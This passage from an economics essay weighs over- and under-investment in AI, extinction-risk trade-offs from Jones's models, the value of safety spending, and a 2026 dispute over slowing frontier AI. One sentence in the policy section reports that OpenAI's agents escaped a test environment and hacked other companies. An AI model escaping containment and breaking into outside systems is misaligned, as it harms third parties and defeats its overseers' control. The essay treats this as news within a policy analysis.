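| Profitable but harmful | $15 billion | −$8 billion | +$5 billion | −$3 billion |
| Wasteful | $6 billion | +$1 billion | −$4 billion | −$3 billion |

Well-informed investors would fund profitable projects and reject the rest. Society would then get too little investment if many useful projects were unprofitable, and too much if many profitable ones did harm. Investors would miss profits only if something stopped them from funding profitable projects.

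### Benefits that go to users and imitators

Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, concluded that American companies capture only a tiny fraction of the benefit of new technology. In a 2004 version of the study, he put the share at about 2%. In his estimate, innovators keep about 7% of the benefit at first, and competition erodes that income by about a fifth each year. If the benefit itself lasts forever and we discount it at 9% a year:

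share kept = 7% × 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.20) = 2.2%

The 2% includes only profit above a normal return, so an AI developer could keep only 2% and still cover the full cost of its staff and data centres. The figure is also an average across many industries over half a century, and a company with few rivals would keep more.

AI users seem to be doing well too. Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh that Meta gains far more from using Anthropic's models, for example to improve its advertising algorithms, than Anthropic earns from selling them.

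But large gains to users don't prove that the world has too few data centres. Suppose the keenest customer would pay up to $100 for an hour of computing, the least keen would pay up to $20, and everyone pays $20. Most customers get a bargain, but nobody would pay $20 for one more hour. If supplying that hour costs $20, there is no reason to build more data centres.

Research is different because a company must decide whether to create a product at all. If a discovery costs $10 billion, benefits the world by $100 billion and earns its inventor $5 billion, no company will pay for it. The case that society invests too little is therefore much stronger for research than for data centres, unless developers with market power are limiting supply to keep prices high.

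### Reasons to refuse a profitable bet

Investors might refuse even the earlier $1 bet that has a 10% chance of paying $30 and is worth $3 on average.

Investors may expect a special tax on AI profits or rules that stop them from selling the product. The bet stays profitable on average unless the government takes more than two thirds of the winnings. Such a tax would discourage good projects, but it could also discourage harmful ones.

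They may also dislike odds they can't estimate. An investor who thinks the chance of success is between 2% and 18%, and who assumes the lowest figure, will value the bet at 60 cents.

The managers who choose projects often have more to lose than the shareholders. A shareholder with stakes in fifty companies would want all of them to take bets like this, but a manager who will be fired if the project fails has a 90% chance of losing their job. The whole company can also be in danger. Wachter and Wachter warn that the five largest spenders risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment.

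Managers who fear for their jobs can also spend too much, because they have an excuse if they lose money alongside every rival but not if they alone miss the boom. The companies have repeatedly raised their spending plans, so this fear may now push managers more toward spending too much than too little.

### Five firms and one prize

Suppose five equally good companies compete to build a product worth $1 trillion to whichever finishes first. Each has a 20% chance of winning, so each can sensibly spend up to $200 billion. If all five do, together they spend the product's entire value.

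Now suppose each company thinks it has a 40% chance. Each will spend up to $400 billion, for a total of $2 trillion. The five chances add up to 200%, so at least some of the companies must be wrong.

| | Each expects a 20% chance | Each expects a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per company | $200 billion | $400 billion |
| Total spending | $1 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Winner's profit | $800 billion | $600 billion |
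| Each loser's loss | $200 billion | $400 billion |
| Combined result | Zero | $1 trillion loss |

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that competition can push an industry's research spending above the level that is best for society, because rivals duplicate each other's work. This can happen even if every company judges its chances correctly. In the first column, the companies together gain nothing from a $1 trillion invention, although one of them alone might have produced it for $200 billion.

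The race could still benefit the public. If users gain $3 trillion on top of the prize, society gains a net $2 trillion even when the companies spend $2 trillion. The net gain would have been $3.6 trillion if one company's $400 billion had been enough.

AI companies probably waste less than this, because a loser can put its data centres to other uses. SpaceX, for example, rents computing capacity to AI developers. If the four losers in the second column recovered 60 cents on each dollar from outside customers, the combined loss would fall from $1 trillion to $40 billion. Spending on the losing models is harder to recover.

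### Cheap credit and shared optimism

Borrowing can make a bad project attractive to its owner. Suppose a developer builds a $100 million data centre with $10 million of its own money and a $90 million loan at 6%. The data centre is equally likely to bring in $140 million or $40 million within a year. On average it brings in $90 million, $10 million less than it cost.

In the good case, the owner repays $95.4 million and keeps $44.6 million. In the bad case, the lender takes the $40 million and the owner loses only the original $10 million. On average, the owner receives $22.3 million for a $10 million stake, and the lender receives $67.7 million for a $90 million loan.

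A careful lender would refuse, because even if it took the whole $140 million in the good case, it would only just get its $90 million back on average. Such projects go ahead only if lenders misjudge the risk or can pass it to someone else. This is a reason to worry about data centres financed with 90% debt, such as Meta's Hyperion, although Meta's promise to cover part of any loss protects Hyperion's lenders.

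Optimistic companies also tend to do most of the building. If a data centre will earn $100 million and five companies' estimates typically miss by $30 million either way, the highest estimate will be about $135 million on average, and the company that made it will outbid the others. Experienced bidders can correct for this when their errors are independent, but not easily when all five rely on the same forecast of AI progress, because their estimates can then agree and still be wrong.

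### When investors lose and the public gains

British railway shares lost about two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, but the country ended up with about 6,000 miles of track. The American telecoms companies WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, after the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s. Other companies later used the surplus cable to carry internet traffic cheaply.

Investors can lose money on a project that benefits society, because they receive only part of the value it creates. Suppose a railway costs £100 million and earns £60 million in fares over its life, while passengers and traders gain £90 million more than they pay. The investors lose £40 million, but society as a whole, including the investors, gains £50 million.

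Some failed railways were not useful, however. A second line between the same two towns might have taken most of its passengers from the first. Its fare revenue would have overstated its benefit to society, and the company could have made a profit while adding almost no benefit.

An AI crash would also leave behind less than the railway crash did, because chips lose value much faster than track. Buildings and power connections could still serve new owners for decades, but the public would benefit from surplus chips only if someone quickly found good uses for them. Published research would last longer than the chips, since anyone could use it even after the company that funded it failed.

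### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

These examples leave out harm to people who neither invest in AI nor use it. The largest possible harm is human extinction, which some AI researchers fear could follow if people lost control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much of this risk would be worth accepting for faster growth.

In the simplest version of the model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by *g* and brings a probability δ of extinction. It is best to continue as long as:

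δ × v ≤ g

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers typically value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year. If the yearly extinction risk is 1%, the cost is 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption, so it is worth using AI. If the risk is 2%, the cost is 12%, and it is best to stop using it immediately. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how sensitive the answer is to the risk.

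As people get richer, they have more to lose, so *v* rises. At a yearly risk of 1%, they should stop once *v* reaches ten. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, γ (η in *GATE*), which determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The second row below applies Jones's formula to *GATE*'s default setting.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
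|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1.45 | 8.8 | 2.4-fold | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

In the first row, people accept a seemingly absurd one-in-three chance of extinction because the reward is enormous and, with a γ of 1, they never come close to having enough. The model also assumes no growth without AI. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, an analysis of the model for non-economists, shows that ordinary growth weakens the case for high risks. If the economy would grow by 2% anyway, AI adds only eight percentage points. By a rough calculation, this cuts the 40 years in the first row to 20 and the accepted risk to 18%.

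In a second version, the risk comes all at once when people adopt AI, and AI may also help them live longer. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth accepting if, without AI, growth would be 2% a year and life expectancy would be 100 years.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
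| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For the more cautious values of γ, even unlimited consumption hardly raises the acceptable risk, because people who already have plenty gain little from more. Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk a lot, because longer lives directly offset a greater chance of dying and don't become less valuable as people get richer.

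The medical benefits of AI could therefore determine whether the risk is acceptable. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites in a later paper, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the survey phrased the question. At a γ of 2, either risk is too high if AI brings only growth, but easily acceptable if AI also halves the death rate.

Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the risk of extinction is much worse, because no one would survive to rebuild. But giving more weight to future generations can raise the acceptable risk in Jones's model. If AI doubles life expectancy, future people also live longer, and the acceptable risk rises to about 90% when Jones almost stops discounting the future.

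### Why great benefits justify safety more than speed

In Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, AI arrives at a given time whatever people do, and they choose how much to spend on making it safer. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, the best choice satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a 1% risk and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%. Americans should then spend just under 1.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk.

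That is a deliberately low estimate. Jones's main case assumes that society can eliminate at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable portion. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending hardly reduced it.

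For the United States, 8.1% of GDP is more than $2.5 trillion a year, over three times the worldwide capex of the five largest AI spenders. Nobody knows whether spending that much would buy much safety. There may not be enough trained researchers or good ideas to use the money well, and the model includes no extra cost for expanding quickly. Still, its central argument requires only a small risk and some way to reduce it, without placing any value on future generations.

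AI's potential value justifies making it safer much more easily than it justifies building it faster, though people sometimes argue that it justifies both. Suppose the future with AI is worth $100 trillion if things go well, and there is a 10% chance of losing it all. Safety work that reduces the risk to 9% is worth $1 trillion. If the future is worth $1,000 trillion instead, the same safety work is worth $10 trillion.

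Now suppose the world could get AI a year sooner, which would make a good future 2% more valuable but raise the risk from 10% to 13%. The expected value would fall from 90% of the original sum to 0.87 × 1.02 = 88.7%, whether the future is worth $100 trillion or $1,000 trillion. Getting AI sooner is worthwhile in this example only if it adds less than about 1.8 percentage points of risk.

AI companies have little reason to make this comparison, because they would bear only a small part of the harm. Jones also told Stanford University's business school that the entrepreneurs designing AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

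### The dispute over pace

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused training new models. A week later, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

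The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI progress if that became necessary. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

For example, suppose an AI developer earns an extra $10 billion by racing, but racing also creates $15 billion of expected harm, split equally between its owners and its only rival's owners. Racing leaves the developer $2.5 billion better off whatever the rival does. But if both race, each earns an extra $10 billion and suffers $15 billion of expected harm, so they would prefer a rule that held both back, even before counting harm to the public.

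In September, the leaders of the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that they could slow down without asking for anything in return. He prefers to discipline AI companies through product liability, which lets people harmed by a product sue its maker, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

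Liability works well for ordinary harm, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Suppose Anthropic, worth about $1.76 trillion in November, took a 0.1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm would be $100 billion, but the expected cost to its shareholders would be less than $2 billion.

In November, Dario Amodei proposed legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. One limit on self-improvement would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Amodei still opposes stopping altogether because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI's benefits would be great, and he believes AI can be built safely (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,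 2026).

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping rules to serve their own interests, often by keeping out competitors. *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (Political Wire, 2026) raises the same suspicion. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) notes that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

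We can't tell from the request alone whether the companies are sincere, since they might make it because they fear disaster or because they want less competition. The details of the rules are better evidence. A compliance cost of $50 million a year would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Rules that apply only to the largest developers would avoid this problem. A wait between models probably hurts the leaders most, because it gives their rivals time to catch up.

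Patel thinks caution is already costing the leaders money. In August, he said that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models and that regulation slows them much more than it slows Chinese developers of open-weight models. If so, the rules are a poor way to protect the leaders' profits. They are also less effective as a safety measure, because less cautious developers could close the gap.

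### What a delay costs

If AI will eventually prevent deaths and raise incomes, a delay also harms the people who die or stay poor in the meantime. We can roughly compare this harm with the danger that the delay might avoid.

Suppose AI will eventually add $50 trillion a year to world output and halve the death rate, as in Jones's optimistic case. World consumption is about $92 trillion a year. If everyone's remaining life is worth 180 years of their consumption, each percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to losing about $166 trillion. Going a year without the extra $50 trillion is then as bad as adding about 0.3 percentage points of extinction risk.

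About 60 million people die each year, so a one-year delay would also mean 30 million deaths, or 0.37% of the world's population. With both losses included, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. For a single 75-day wait, the threshold is about 0.14 percentage points, or one in 700.

These thresholds are probably too high. New medicines would take years to halve the death rate, and many of the people they saved would be old, with fewer years left than the average victim of human extinction. The calculation also ignores future generations, who would lose everything if humanity went extinct but little from a short delay. But people in poor countries may value their remaining lives at less than 180 years of consumption, which would raise the thresholds.

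Supporters of faster development must therefore assume that more investment would bring the benefits forward, and that each year gained adds less than about 0.7 percentage points of risk. Someone who thinks the total risk is 0.1% can easily accept the second assumption, but someone who thinks it is 10% must believe that extra time would do little to reduce the risk.

Supporters of a slower pace must assume that researchers would use the time to make AI safer, and that other developers and countries would slow down too. If rivals continued, a delay could lead to more deaths and lower incomes without reducing the danger. Supporters must also assume that governments can write rules that limit dangerous development without protecting today's leading developers from competition.

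A slower pace doesn't necessarily require less AI investment. During a 60- to 90-day wait before releasing a new model, a developer could use its chips to serve customers or test the model. Investors would lose much more if rules kept the best models off the market for years, because the chips would lose most of their value before those models could earn anything.
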